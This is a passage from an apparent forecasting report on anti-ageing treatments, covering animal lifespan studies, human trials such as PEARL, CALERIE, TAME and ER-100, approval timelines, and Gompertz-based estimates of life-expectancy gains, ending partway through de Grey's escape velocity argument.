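The percentage gain in remaining life depends heavily on when treatment starts. If the untreated mice had been younger, with 53 weeks left, the same extra 9.6 weeks would have been a gain of 18%. Even the 7% overstates the gain in life expectancy at birth, because the experiment included only mice that had already reached 124 weeks, and animals that died younger could not have benefited.

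| Treatment | Sex | Age at start | Gain in remaining life | Gain in total life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reprogramming | Males | 28.5 months | 109% | 7% |
| Oxytocin and an Alk5 inhibitor | Males | 25 months | 73% | 14% |
| Semaglutide | Females | 20 months | About 70% | 12% |
| Dasatinib and quercetin | Both | 24–27 months | 36% | About 6% |

Reprogramming ranks first among the treatments by how much it extends remaining life, but close to last by how much it extends total life. An old patient would care more about remaining life, but a forecaster needs the effect on total life and the share of people who live long enough to start treatment.

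*逆轉衰老？* (楊, 2026) reports that scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, gave frail mice the hormone oxytocin and a drug that blocks a signal involved in inflammation and scarring. Females had no lasting benefit.

Another Berkeley team gave healthy old female mice semaglutide, the obesity and diabetes drug that millions of people already inject. The mice gained 92 days over a median lifespan of 742, according to McAllen (2026) in *Weight-loss jabs may slow biological ageing, landmark new study suggests*. The drug makes mice eat less, so the team also compared it with a diet that cut calories by 24%. The drug did better on some measures, including spatial memory and blood sugar control, according to NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* (2026). That comparison lasted five months and did not cover lifespan, so eating less could still explain the longer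 lives.

### Dogs and monkeys

Pet dogs share their owners' homes and get many of the same diseases, which makes them a better model for people than caged mice. Two large dog trials are under way, but neither has lifespan results yet. One is testing weekly rapamycin in large, middle-aged dogs. It had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and should follow them for three years.

The other belongs to the American company Loyal, which is testing a daily pill called LOY-002 in 1,300 older dogs at 70 clinics. Loyal (2026) announced in January that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted the pill's safety data. The agency had already accepted that the pill had a "reasonable expectation" of effectiveness, a lower standard than proof but enough for conditional approval. Veterinary Practice News' *$100M raised to advance canine longevity drug toward FDA review* reports that one major part of the application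 is still to come. The pill could therefore go on sale before anyone knows whether it lengthens dogs' lives.

The most encouraging primate result is in marmosets, small monkeys with short lives. The Barshop Institute (2025) in San Antonio says its scientists have concluded that rapamycin extends marmosets' lives. Lamming gives a preliminary figure of 15%, from 66 middle-aged animals, and notes that the full results are unpublished. With so few animals, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. However, *Inhibition of mTORC1 by rapamycin results in feedback activation of AktS473* found that rapamycin worsened signs of arthritis in the marmosets' joints.

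Studies of larger monkeys have measured signs of ageing rather than survival. *Metformin* (Abou Zaki and El-Osta, 2024) discusses an experiment, also recorded in *The Anti-Aging Mechanism of Metformin*, in which male macaques took the drug for 40 months. Their "ageing clocks", which estimate age from chemical changes in cells, slowed. *Attenuation of primate aging via systemic infusion of senescence-resistant mesenchymal progenitor cells* (Siddique, Shakir and Li, 2025) describes old macaques that received infusions of genetically altered human cells. Their memory, bones and immune function improved, and their estimated ages fell. But a clock reading is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, and nobody has shown that a monkey whose clock slows will live longer.

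### Would the results carry over to people?

A large percentage gain in lifespan may only mean that the untreated animals died early. The biggest rapamycin effect in Lamming's review, 43%, comes from an experiment in which untreated males lived 509 days. The treated males lived about 728 days, which is still less than the medians of 750 and 817 days for untreated males in the 2018 and 2019 rounds of the testing programme. Something was probably killing the mice in that experiment early, and rapamycin may have protected them from it without slowing their ageing.

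The semaglutide result has the same weakness. Treated females lived to about 834 days, while the programme's untreated females lived to 876 and 893. The rapamycin–trametinib result is more convincing. Treated females lived to about 1,100 days and males to 912, which is 23% and 12% longer than the programme's untreated mice of 2019. These comparisons are rough because the strains differ, but they suggest that the pair's headline figures of 35% and 27% overstate how much it slows ageing.

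Benefits also tend to shrink in longer-lived species. Changing a single gene can double a roundworm's lifespan, but no single-gene change has a comparable effect in mammals. Astaxanthin lengthens the lives of worms by 16–30% and of male mice by 12%, but has no effect on the lifespan of female mice. 4-phenylbutyrate worked in flies but failed in mice. Animals that live long may already have much of the protection that these treatments provide, and people live about thirty times as long as mice. The 15% gain in marmosets would be an exception if it held up, because rapamycin often achieves about the same gain in mice.

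Mice also differ from people in the diseases they face. By 24 months, about half of the untreated females and 70% of the males in Gkioni and colleagues' experiment had liver tumours, so a drug that delays cancer can lengthen a mouse's life considerably. Eliminating cancer would add only about three years to Japanese life expectancy. Rapamycin can weaken the immune system and raise blood fats and blood sugar in people. Side effects that don't harm a laboratory mouse, which rarely encounters dangerous germs or develops clogged arteries, could cancel much of the benefit in a 75-year-old.

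Eating less has been tested in primates for longer than any other anti-ageing treatment, and the two main studies disagreed. In the late 1980s the University of Wisconsin and the National Institute on Aging each began feeding rhesus monkeys about 30% less than a comparison group. In the Wisconsin study of 76 monkeys, those fed less lived longer, and its 2014 report found that the comparison group died at 1.8 times their rate. The National Institute on Aging, which studied 121 monkeys, reported in 2012 that eating less had made no difference to survival.

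Differences between the comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. The comparison monkeys in Wisconsin could eat as much as they liked of a food that was 28.5% sugar. Those at the National Institute on Aging got measured portions of a food that was 3.9% sugar, and they were slimmer. In 2017 the two teams analysed their data together and concluded that eating less improves health and survival in monkeys. Lamming also counts it as a success. But if the benefit appears mainly in comparison with overfed animals, much of it may come from avoiding obesity and diabetes, which ordinary medicine already treats. The effect in monkeys that already eat moderately could be close to zero, even though eating less extends the lives of mice by 18–26%.

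Both monkey studies took more than twenty years to produce these results. A lifespan trial of a new drug in macaques that began in 2027 would not produce results until about 2050, too late to inform a forecast for that year.

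## Human trials of treatments aimed at ageing

No trial has yet shown that any treatment slows human ageing or lengthens the lives of healthy people. Researchers have tested senolytics, rapamycin, metformin and eating less, mostly in small, short trials, and the larger trials have been disappointing. In 2026 an American company began the first human trial of partial reprogramming, and early results from three patients are encouraging. If everything went well, regulators might approve a first drug for ageing in about 2035, probably an old drug with a modest effect.

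### What a trial would have to show

A lifespan experiment like those in mice would take about forty years in people who started treatment at 60. Researchers could instead count deaths over a few years, but the number of people needed depends heavily on how well the treatment works.

Americans aged 70 have a 1.81% yearly risk of death. Suppose a drug slowed their ageing, so that the risk doubled every ten years instead of every seven and a half. After five years their risk would be only 11% lower than without the drug, and over those five years the drug would prevent about 6% of deaths. By the usual statistical standards, detecting such a small difference takes about 8,000 deaths, and therefore a trial with some 80,000 people. A treatment that gave 70-year-olds the risk of 60-year-olds would prevent about half of the deaths, so a trial with 800 people would be enough.

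A treatment that made people ten years younger would be fairly easy to recognise, but most of the mouse results suggest that a drug would slow ageing only a little, which would be harder to detect.

To keep trials affordable, researchers usually measure outcomes that appear sooner or more often than death. They can count new cases of disease, test how fast people walk, or use a surrogate endpoint such as a blood marker. Regulators accept blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Other plausible surrogates have failed. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs made heartbeats more regular, but in a trial of about 1,500 patients, 63 people taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 taking a placebo.

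The US Food and Drug Administration has never approved a drug to treat ageing itself, so companies usually test their treatments against one disease, which gives them a recognised endpoint and a market. A successful trial shows that the treatment helps with that disease, but not whether it benefits the rest of the body.

### Why ageing clocks are not yet proof

The most popular surrogate for ageing is the ageing clock. Researchers build one by finding the chemical marks on DNA, or the proteins in the blood, that best predict people's ages or how soon they will die. Several clocks predict these well, and people whose clocks read older than their real age tend to die earlier.

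A drug that lowers the reading on an ageing clock may not delay death. Grey hair also predicts age, but dyeing it has no effect on survival. Some of the marks a clock measures may cause ageing, while others only accompany it, and a drug could change only those that accompany it.

Different clocks can also give conflicting results for the same people. In the CALERIE trial, researchers randomly assigned 220 healthy, non-obese American adults either to cut their calories by a quarter for two years or to eat as usual. Waziry, Belsky and colleagues later applied three clocks to the participants' blood samples. One clock, which estimates the current speed of ageing, showed the people who ate less ageing 2–3% more slowly. The other two, which estimate how much ageing has built up so far, showed no effect. They may have missed a real slowdown, because ageing 3% more slowly for two years would reduce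 the total by only about three weeks. In that case, the benefit would be tiny unless it lasted or grew with many more years of dieting.

Trials of omega-3 supplements have the same problem of size. In a European trial of people over 70, taking omega-3 for three years lowered their age by about three months on several clocks. A much larger American trial, with almost 26,000 people, found no reduction in deaths over five years. The clocks could still be right, because by the Gompertz law, being three months younger lowers the risk of death by only about 2%, and even the American trial was far too small to detect that.

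Ageing clocks are also harder to interpret in sick patients. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of an experimental drug for lung scarring in which six protein-based clocks gave lower age estimates after treatment. Serious illness can change the proteins that a clock measures, so a drug that eased the lung disease could lower the estimates without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. The two effects are hard to separate.

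Negative results are just as hard to interpret. *DNA Methylation Signatures of Cellular Senescence Are Not Reversed by Senolytic Treatment* includes data from 19 people who took dasatinib and quercetin, two senolytics that together had lengthened the lives of old mice, three days a month for six months. The treatment did not reverse the DNA marks associated with senescent cells. The drugs may have killed few of these cells, or the marks may be a poor guide to how many remain.

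Researchers could test whether ageing clocks predict a treatment's benefits by tracking the clocks in a long trial that also counted diseases and deaths. The trial would need a treatment that works, because otherwise there would be no benefit to predict. Researchers will therefore probably have to prove the first ageing drug's benefits without a validated clock, but trials of later drugs might use a clock that the first trial had helped to validate.

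### Senolytics

The American company Unity Biotechnology made the most serious commercial attempt to turn senolytics into medicines. It injected its drugs into the diseased part of the body, which limits side effects elsewhere. The table shows its four main trials and the largest published trial of dasatinib with quercetin, all of them randomised.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Primary endpoint | Result |
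|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity, knee arthritis (2020) | 183 | Placebo injection | Pain after 12 weeks | No benefit |
| Unity, diabetic eye disease (2022–2023) | 65 | Sham injection | Safety | No serious safety problem |
| Unity, wet macular degeneration (2023) | About 50 | Standard eye drug | Eyesight up to 24 weeks | Missed target |
| Unity, diabetic eye disease (2025) | About 50 | Standard eye drug | Eyesight at 20–24 weeks | Narrowly missed target |
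| Dasatinib and quercetin, bone (2024) | 60 | No senolytic | Bone breakdown at 20 weeks | No benefit |

The knee trial was Unity's biggest setback. Nobody established whether the single injection had removed many senescent cells from the patients' joints, so the result is stronger evidence against that drug than against removing senescent cells in general. Unity then tested a different drug in the eye. In the first eye trial, treated patients could read about five more letters on an eye chart after 48 weeks than patients who had a sham injection, but the trial was so small that this could be chance. The last trial was meant to show that the drug was about as good as the standard treatment, and narrowly failed to do so. Unity dismissed its staff in 2025 and moved to dissolve.

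The bone trial tested dasatinib and quercetin in healthy women aged 62 to 88, who took the drugs for two or three days every four weeks. Senolytics had already prevented age-related bone loss in mice. The primary endpoint in *Effects of intermittent senolytic therapy on bone metabolism in postmenopausal women* (2024) was the blood level of a substance that bone releases as it breaks down. After 20 weeks, it had fallen by 4.1% in the treated women and by 7.7% in the untreated women. The treatment was expected to produce the larger fall, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A marker of bone formation rose by 16% in the first month, but this increase had disappeared by the end of the trial.

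The researchers then looked separately at the third of women with the highest activity of p16, the senescence marker, in certain immune cells. In this group, bone density at the wrist rose by 2.7% in the treated women relative to the untreated women. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, overstates this result by treating it as confirmation that senolytics help people who have many senescent cells. The group contained only about 20 women, treated and untreated together, and *Immune–metabolic convergence in skeletal remodeling disorders* points out that the finding came from a post-hoc analysis. The blood test also reveals little about senescent cells in the bone itself, as *Senescent immune cells, inflammaging, and bone loss* notes. A new trial that enrolled only women with high p16 could test the idea properly.

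Other studies of the two drugs have been even smaller. *A Mechanism‐Based Framework for Anti‐Aging Strategies* lists a pilot study of 14 patients with lung scarring, whose physical function improved. That study had no comparison group, and patients often do better on a second walking test simply because they try harder. The paper also lists a short study in diabetic kidney disease, in which the number of senescent cells in fat and skin fell, suggesting that the drugs reach at least some of their targets in people. In *Senolytic therapy in mild Alzheimer's disease*, Gonzales, Garbarino and colleagues (2023) gave the drugs to five patients, mainly to find out whether such a trial was feasible and whether the drugs reached the brain.

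Fisetin is in several human trials, although it failed to lengthen life in the large mouse experiment. *Exploring the Senotherapeutic Potential of Polyphenols in Aging and Disease* lists trials with 34 to 70 participants, most of which measure changes in blood or tissue markers. One trial is due to give 40 people over 65 with several diseases either fisetin or a placebo. Its primary endpoint is a protein linked to inflammation, and it should finish in 2034. According to *Natural Bioactive Compounds Targeting Key Hallmarks of Aging*, nobody has completed a large, late-stage trial of fisetin.

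*Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* counts fewer than ten human studies of senolytics published by 2026, of which only a minority were randomised. These trials are too few and too small to rule out a useful senolytic, but they make it unlikely that researchers have missed a large effect from the first generation of these drugs.

### The first reprogramming trial

The Boston company Life Biosciences (2026) announced in January that the FDA had allowed it to test partial reprogramming in people. Its treatment, ER-100, uses the three genes that had restored sight in mice. A doctor injects a virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient takes doxycycline for 56 days to switch them on. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes a man in his early seventies who received an injection in California in April after having glaucoma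 for decades. Glaucoma damages the nerve that connects the eye to the brain, and existing treatments can slow the damage but not repair it.

According to Syfrah's *NCT07290244* (2025), a copy of the official registry entry, the company wants to enrol 18 people in the trial, some with glaucoma and some with a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. There is no control group, and everyone involved knows who has had the treatment. All 22 primary endpoints concern safety, including side effects, blood tests and any worsening of sight. Improvement in sight is a secondary endpoint. The company expects to have the main safety data in May 2027 and will follow patients until 2032.

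In October 2026, Life Biosciences presented results for its first three glaucoma patients at a meeting of American eye doctors (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). According to *Pipeline*, a summary on the company's website, none of the three had a serious side effect in the first 56 days. An independent safety board has recommended going ahead with a dose three times as high.

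Two of the three patients also did better on a standard test in which the patient presses a button on seeing a faint light at any of about fifty points across the field of view. In both, at least 28% of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, the unit doctors use for sensitivity to light. This is promising, but in eyes with advanced glaucoma a damaged point can vary by that much from one test to the next, and people tend to improve with practice. A randomised trial is needed to show whether the treatment contributed to the improvement.

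Even a clear success would not show that reprogramming lengthens life, because glaucoma takes people's sight but doesn't kill them. The treated cells are also nerve cells, which no longer divide and so are less likely to become cancerous than liver or gut cells. Pete Williams, an eye researcher quoted in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026), says it is still unclear whether the treated cells would really be younger or could help people live longer. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it was not trying to rejuvenate the whole body "at this point in time".

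Success would still matter for longer-term forecasts. Nobody had tried this treatment in a person until 2026, and a severe reaction or a tumour in the first patients could have set the field back by many years. Results from the remaining patients and the five years of follow-up will show whether that danger has passed. Life Biosciences has also tested the approach in mice with liver disease, and a human trial in liver disease would provide much more evidence about ageing than a trial in the eye.

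### Rapamycin, metformin and eating less

Rapamycin has the best record in mice, but the main trial in healthy people, PEARL, found little benefit. Volunteers aged 50 to 85 took 5 mg or 10 mg of rapamycin or a placebo once a week for 48 weeks, and 114 completed the trial. The primary endpoint, the amount of fat around the internal organs, did not change significantly at either dose. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain, but with several outcomes, two doses and two sexes, a few favourable results are likely by chance. The capsules delivered only about a third as much rapamycin into the blood as the standard product, so the trial tested a much lower dose than planned. It did show that older people can take such a dose for a year without serious harm.

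A related drug, RTB101, got much further in testing. The American company resTORbio developed it to strengthen older people's immune systems, and it also acts on mTOR. In a trial of about 650 people, 19% of those on the best dose caught a respiratory infection over 16 weeks, compared with 28% on placebo. The company then ran a larger trial with about 1,000 people aged 65 and over, which is the closest thing so far to a full-scale test of a drug based on the biology of ageing. The drug failed, with roughly a quarter of each group falling ill. The results may differ partly because the second trial counted anyone with symptoms, while the first required a laboratory test.

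Participants in CALERIE who were assigned to cut their calories by 25% managed about 12% on average. They lost a tenth of their weight, and their blood pressure and cholesterol improved. The two primary endpoints were resting metabolism (adjusted for weight) and body temperature, both of which fall in animals that live longer when underfed. Neither was significantly lower than in the comparison group after two years. Eating less therefore made healthy people healthier by the usual medical measures, without clear evidence that it slowed their ageing. Few people are likely to cut more without the motivation and professional help these volunteers had, although obesity drugs may change that.

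Metformin became a candidate partly because of British medical records in which diabetics on the drug seemed to outlive people without diabetes. A later Danish study found no such advantage. The best randomised evidence comes from a trial of diabetes prevention. Starting in the 1990s, the Diabetes Prevention Program gave metformin, a placebo or help with diet and exercise to about 3,200 Americans at high risk of diabetes. After 21 years, the death rate in the metformin group was almost the same as in the placebo group. The result is consistent with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to a quarter more, and some people in the placebo group later took metformin too. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, but a large one does not fit these figures.

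The American Federation for Aging Research wants to test whether metformin delays age-related disease in a trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). About 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes would take metformin or a placebo, and over six years the researchers would count deaths and new cases of heart disease, stroke, cancer and dementia. Counting several diseases together gives many more events than counting deaths alone, so 3,000 people could be enough. The design would also let regulators approve a drug for ageing without defining ageing, by requiring the drug to delay several age-related diseases at once. The organisers discussed this plan with the FDA in 2015. Ten years later they had still not raised the full cost, which they put at tens of millions of dollars. Metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company stands to profit from paying for the trial.

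### The earliest date for an approved ageing treatment

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry association, has published average success rates and durations for 2011–2020. The table uses six years for phase 3 instead of the association's average of 3.3, because a trial like TAME has to wait for diseases to develop. Both duration columns assume a start in January 2028.

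| Step | Drugs that pass | New drug | Existing drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 2.3 years | Skipped |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 3.6 years | Skipped |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 6 years | 6 years |
| Official review | 91% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| **Total** | **7.9%** | **13.2 years** | **7.3 years** |
| **Approval** | | **2041** | **2035** |

Without help from AI, the earliest plausible date is therefore about 2035 for a drug that doctors already use, such as metformin or rapamycin, and about 2040 for a new one. These dates assume that no step fails and that somebody pays for phase 3 straight away, which is doubtful given the history of TAME.

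Phase 3 is the step most likely to change the dates. If a new drug had a very large effect, the researchers might see it after three years and stop early, which would bring approval forward to 2038. A validated ageing clock could save about as much time, but there isn't one yet. There is less time to save in phases 1 and 2. According to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT04313634*, the bone trial ran from June 2020 to June 2023 and the researchers reported their results a year later, although each woman took part for only 20 weeks.

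ER-100 could reach the market sooner, but as an eye medicine. If it took the average time for all drugs, 10.5 years from the first injection, it would be approved in late 2036. Gene therapies for the eye can be quicker. Retinal Physician reports that the company Atsena plans to apply for approval of one in 2028, about five years after first giving it to a patient. But a second Atsena therapy has three years of patient data and is only now due to enter phase 3. Both treat rare inherited conditions, for which regulators accept small trials. ER-100 would probably need a larger trial because glaucoma is common, but it could be approved for that condition in the early 2030s. No whole-body reprogramming treatment has begun human trials, so even a fast and successful programme would be unlikely to win approval before the 2040s.

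For a forecast, the chance that a drug is approved matters as much as the date. A typical new drug entering phase 1 has about an 8% chance of approval. If ten ageing drugs entered trials, there would be a 56% chance that at least one succeeded if their fates were independent, but most rest on the same assumption, that what slows ageing in mice will also slow it in people. If that is wrong, nearly all of them will fail. The 8% figure also comes from drugs for recognised diseases, where companies know which endpoint the regulator wants.

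For an existing drug that goes straight into phase 3, the same averages give a 52% chance of success. That is too high for metformin or rapamycin, because the average phase 3 drug has already shown a benefit against its target disease in phase 2. Metformin did not reduce deaths over 21 years, and rapamycin missed its primary endpoint in PEARL. Even RTB101, which had passed phase 2, failed in phase 3.

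## How much an ageing treatment would add to life expectancy

A drug that slowed ageing by a fifth would give a typical 60-year-old about three and a half more years of life, and national death rates would hardly change at first. A cure for ageing would add more than a century to the same person's life. The gain depends mainly on how far the treatment flattens or reverses the rise in the risk of death with age, and on how old people are when they start it.

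### Why curing one disease adds so little

*United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, an official report from 2013, estimates that ending all deaths from heart disease would add almost four years to American life expectancy at birth, and ending all deaths from cancer would add more than three. Together, the two diseases caused over half of American deaths in 1999-2001.

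Curing one disease adds little to life expectancy because causes of death compete. A man who survives a heart attack at 78 still faces cancer, stroke, dementia and pneumonia, and each becomes more likely every year. Take a 60-year-old with a 0.7% yearly risk of death and a Gompertz slope *b* of 0.1, so that the risk rises by about 10% with each year of age. This person lives another 23.1 years on average. Suppose four diseases each cause a quarter of deaths at every age. Curing one of them adds 2.5 years, curing another adds 3.6 more, and curing a third adds 6.4. Each cure adds more than the one before because fewer diseases remain to kill the people it saves. A treatment for ageing would reduce deaths from all four at once, so it could add much more than a cure for any one of them.

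Even the small published gains may be too high. The usual calculation removes one cause of death and leaves the risks from all the others unchanged, which assumes that people saved from heart disease are as healthy as everyone else. Many of them smoke or have diabetes, so they are more likely than average to die soon of something else.

Preventing every death before age 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy in the longest-lived populations, according to Peter Attia MD's account of Olshansky's 2024 paper.

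Demographers use a number called life-table entropy to measure how much a general fall in death rates would achieve. *Changes in life expectancy and life span equality during the COVID-19 epidemic*, a study of Japan, gives the formula as

H = e† / e₀

Life expectancy at birth is e₀, and e† is the average number of years that people lose by dying when they do. At 2024 American death rates, someone who dies at 60 loses 23.6 years and someone who dies at 90 loses 4.6. H is e† divided by e₀. If death rates fall by 1% at every age, life expectancy rises by about H per cent. H is 0 if everybody dies at the same age and 1 if the risk of death is the same at all ages (*Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)*).

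The same calculation works for remaining life expectancy. The 60-year-old in the example has an H of 0.36, so a 1% fall in death rates adds 0.36% to the remaining 23.1 years, or about a month. As medicine prevents more early deaths, e† shrinks, and each further 1% fall in death rates adds less. A cure for ageing would raise H to 1. Halving the risk of death would then double a person's remaining life expectancy, whereas today it adds about six years.

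### A worked example

The average remaining life at 60 is

∫ exp[ −(h/b) · (exp(b·t) − 1) ] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

where h is the yearly risk of death at 60 and t is the number of years since then. The expression inside the integral is the chance of still being alive after t years. Adding up these chances over all future years gives the average time left. With h at 0.7%, the results are:

| Treatment at age 60 | *b* afterwards | Average years left |
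|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 23.1 |
| Ageing slows by 20% | 0.08 | 26.5 |
| Risk halves at every age | 0.10 | 29.1 |
| Risk returns to that of a 50-year-old, then normal ageing | 0.10 | 31.9 |
| Ageing slows by half | 0.05 | 35.1 |
| Cure for ageing: risk stops rising | 0 | 143 |

The untreated figure is close to the 23.6 years that 60-year-old Americans have left at 2024 death rates. A 20% slowdown is a generous guess for a first drug. An animal that aged 20% more slowly throughout its life would live about a quarter longer, roughly the gain from the highest dose of rapamycin in mice, and such effects tend to be smaller in longer-lived species.

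Most of the gain from a cure comes from removing the last part of the rise in the risk of death with age. Slowing ageing by 90% would be an extraordinary success, but it would leave the 60-year-old with about 75 years to live, only about half as many as stopping it completely.

The example also assumes that a reversal moves people back along the same curve, which may be too simple. *Foundations of Gerophysics* describes a model by the biologist Uri Alon in which the body produces damage faster with age but has a limited capacity to remove it. In this model, a treatment that reduces the production of damage stretches the whole survival curve. One that improves removal makes the curve steeper, so people die at more similar ages. This second type of treatment could raise average lifespan without extending the longest lives as much.

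### Where figures like 1,000 years come from

If the yearly risk of death never changes, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk. Freezing the risk at the example's 0.7% gives 143 years. Freezing it at 0.22%, the risk Americans face at 40, gives about 450 years, and freezing it at 0.07%, the risk they face at 20, gives about 1,400.

*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) uses Swiss death rates to calculate how long people would live if their risk of death did not rise with age. If everyone kept the risk of a 30-year-old, half would still be alive after 1,759 years. At the risk of an eight-year-old, the lowest in the Swiss data, half would still be alive after 10,395 years. These figures reflect how rarely young people die in a rich, peaceful country today, not what medicine can do. To give a 60-year-old the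 same low risk, doctors would have to reverse decades of ageing and then keep it from returning.

Efimov and colleagues also modelled a world where doctors could fix everything except mutations in the DNA of body cells. Some mutations kill the cell, and an organ fails when too few cells remain. The liver could last for thousands of years because it replaces lost cells. Nerve cells and heart muscle cells mostly do not divide, so the brain and heart wear out much sooner. When the researchers combined the organs, the median lifespan was between 146 and 194 years.

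That range is rough, because nobody has measured precisely how many mutations kill a cell or how many cells a brain can lose. It is a limit only for treatments that do nothing about mutations, and the model excludes large-scale replacement of cells. But this single kind of unrepaired damage could remove about nine-tenths of the 1,759 years.

### The delay before national figures change

Slowing ageing reduces the risk of death gradually, with no reduction on the day treatment begins. After ten years of ageing 20% more slowly, people have aged eight years instead of ten. With *b* at 0.1, their risk of death is then exp(−0.1 × 2), or 82%, of what it would have been without treatment.

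So even if every adult started taking the drug on the same day, death rates ten years later would be at most 18% lower, which would add about two years to period life expectancy. If only half the population took it, death rates would be 9% lower and the gain would be about one year. Official projections already have life expectancy in the US and the UK rising by about a year per decade, so an extra year would roughly double the pace. New treatments take years to reach most of the people who could benefit, so the gain in the first decade would be smaller still.

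A treatment that reverses ageing would lower death rates at once. If everyone over 60 had the same risk of dying as someone ten years younger, their death rates would fall by 63%, and period life expectancy at 60 would rise from 23.1 to 31.9 more years. If only half of them were treated, it would rise at first by about 3.3 years, less than half the gain from treating everyone, because the untreated half would still die at the old rates. A forecaster who knows only that an "anti-ageing drug" will arrive in 2040 therefore can't say whether period life expectancy in 2045 will change by months or by years.

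Period life expectancy also treats each year's death rates as permanent, so it exaggerates brief shocks. American life expectancy fell by more than two years between 2019 and 2021. Yet *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy in the USA* estimates that a newborn would lose only 0.01 years, and an 80-year-old 0.20 years, if the high death rates of 2021 lasted for three years. For a drug that slows ageing, period life expectancy would instead understate the gain. Ten years after the drug arrived, the period figure would have risen by two years, although people who started taking it at 60 could already expect to gain three and a half.

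### A treatment that arrives after 2050

A treatment that first reaches patients in 2055 cannot change period life expectancy in 2050, but it could greatly raise the cohort life expectancy of today's young people. The next table applies the same Gompertz example to people still alive in 2055, assuming no other medical progress.

| Born | Age in 2055 | Years left, no treatment | Years left, ageing slows by 20% | Years left, ten years younger |
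|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 80 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| 1995 | 60 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| 2015 | 40 | 41.3 | 49.0 | 51.0 |

Slowing ageing adds almost nothing to the life expectancy of 80-year-olds, because they have little time for the benefit to build up. It adds 7.7 years for 40-year-olds, about twice the gap between ONS's central and high-variant projections for girls born in 2024. Reversing ageing by ten years adds six years at 80 and nearly ten at 40, so the starting age matters much less.

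A drug that slows ageing would pose little financial risk to a pension scheme whose members are mostly over 70, even if it arrived soon, but a drug that reverses ageing could pose a significant one. An insurer selling lifelong annuities to people in their thirties is exposed to both kinds of drug, including any whose effects would come too late to appear in a forecast for 2050.

### What economists assume about slower ageing

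When economists estimate the money value of slower ageing, their results depend heavily on how quickly they assume it happens. Ellison, Scott and Sinclair (2021), in *All's Well That Ages Well*, estimate what Americans would be willing to pay for longer and healthier lives. They start by valuing an adult life at about $11.5 million, similar to the values American government agencies use to assess safety rules. They estimate that a slowdown in ageing that added one year to life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion to Americans alive in 2017 and those born later, and that one that added ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion.

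In 2013, the economist Dana Goldman and co-authors including Olshansky estimated a much lower figure of $7.1 trillion for a slowdown that added 2.2 years, counting only people over 51. Ellison and colleagues recalculated their own two-year case for a similar age group, with the same discount rate and value of life, and got $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining threefold difference to Goldman's team phasing in the slowdown gradually, while their own model applies it to everyone immediately. The gradual version is more realistic for a forecast.

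Ellison and colleagues also compare slowing ageing with a single reversal at 65. A newborn would value the first extra year of life expectancy at about $179,000 if it came from slower ageing, but only $104,000 if it came from the reversal, because the reversal's benefit would be so far away. By age 80, the two are worth nearly the same. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, later compared several countries and put the value of one added year at roughly 4–5% of GDP every year.

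These are good arguments for spending more on research, but they are not evidence that life expectancy will rise, because the economists choose the gain first and then calculate its value. *All's Well That Ages Well* includes one case that starts from a real drug, and it shows how fragile such estimates can be. In a study of 41,204 diabetic men, those on metformin had 42–71% fewer new cases of five kinds of age-related illness after five years, and the paper concludes from this that the drug would add 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth. But the men had not been randomly assigned to the drug. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, where people were, metformin made almost no difference to deaths over 21 years. Ellison and colleagues say that they chose metformin because data were available and that readers can scale the result down, and the randomised evidence supports removing most of the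 gain.

### The escape velocity argument

All the examples so far involve one treatment, but Aubrey de Grey's case for very long lives depends on a series of them, each arriving before the benefit of the previous one runs out. *Time to talk SENS*, a 2002 paper by de Grey and several colleagues, argues that drugs which slow the production of damage can only postpone ageing modestly, because the damage is a by-product of normal metabolism, whereas repeatedly removing it could postpone ageing indefinitely.

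De Grey (2004) notes in *Escape Velocity* that among older people, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine lowered death rates at every age by 10% a year, people's risk would stay level as they grew older. Under this Gompertz pattern, period life expectancy would then rise by one year per year. De Grey calculates that if this continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People slightly too old when the treatments arrived would die frail, while those slightly younger would never become frail.

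Escape velocity would require nearly five times the fastest pace in any of the seven American periods since 1900, sustained indefinitely. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, makes a more modest version of the argument. A child of the 1950s might have survived thanks to the polio vaccine, then statins, then a new cancer drug, and a typical adult today has about 40 years in which more breakthroughs could come. That is true, but as Steele acknowledges, this kind of progress has been adding only a couple of months to life expectancy per year.

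De Grey's answer is that rejuvenation would work differently from ordinary medicine. Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an excerpt from his 2007 book, sets out the steps:

1. A first set of therapies makes 60-year-olds biologically 40. It removes the "easy" damage but leaves the "difficult" damage.
2. Twenty years later these people are 80, with bodies like those of 60-year-olds. They have 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 years' worth of difficult damage.
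3. The original therapies would now take perhaps ten years off their biological age, and less each time after that.
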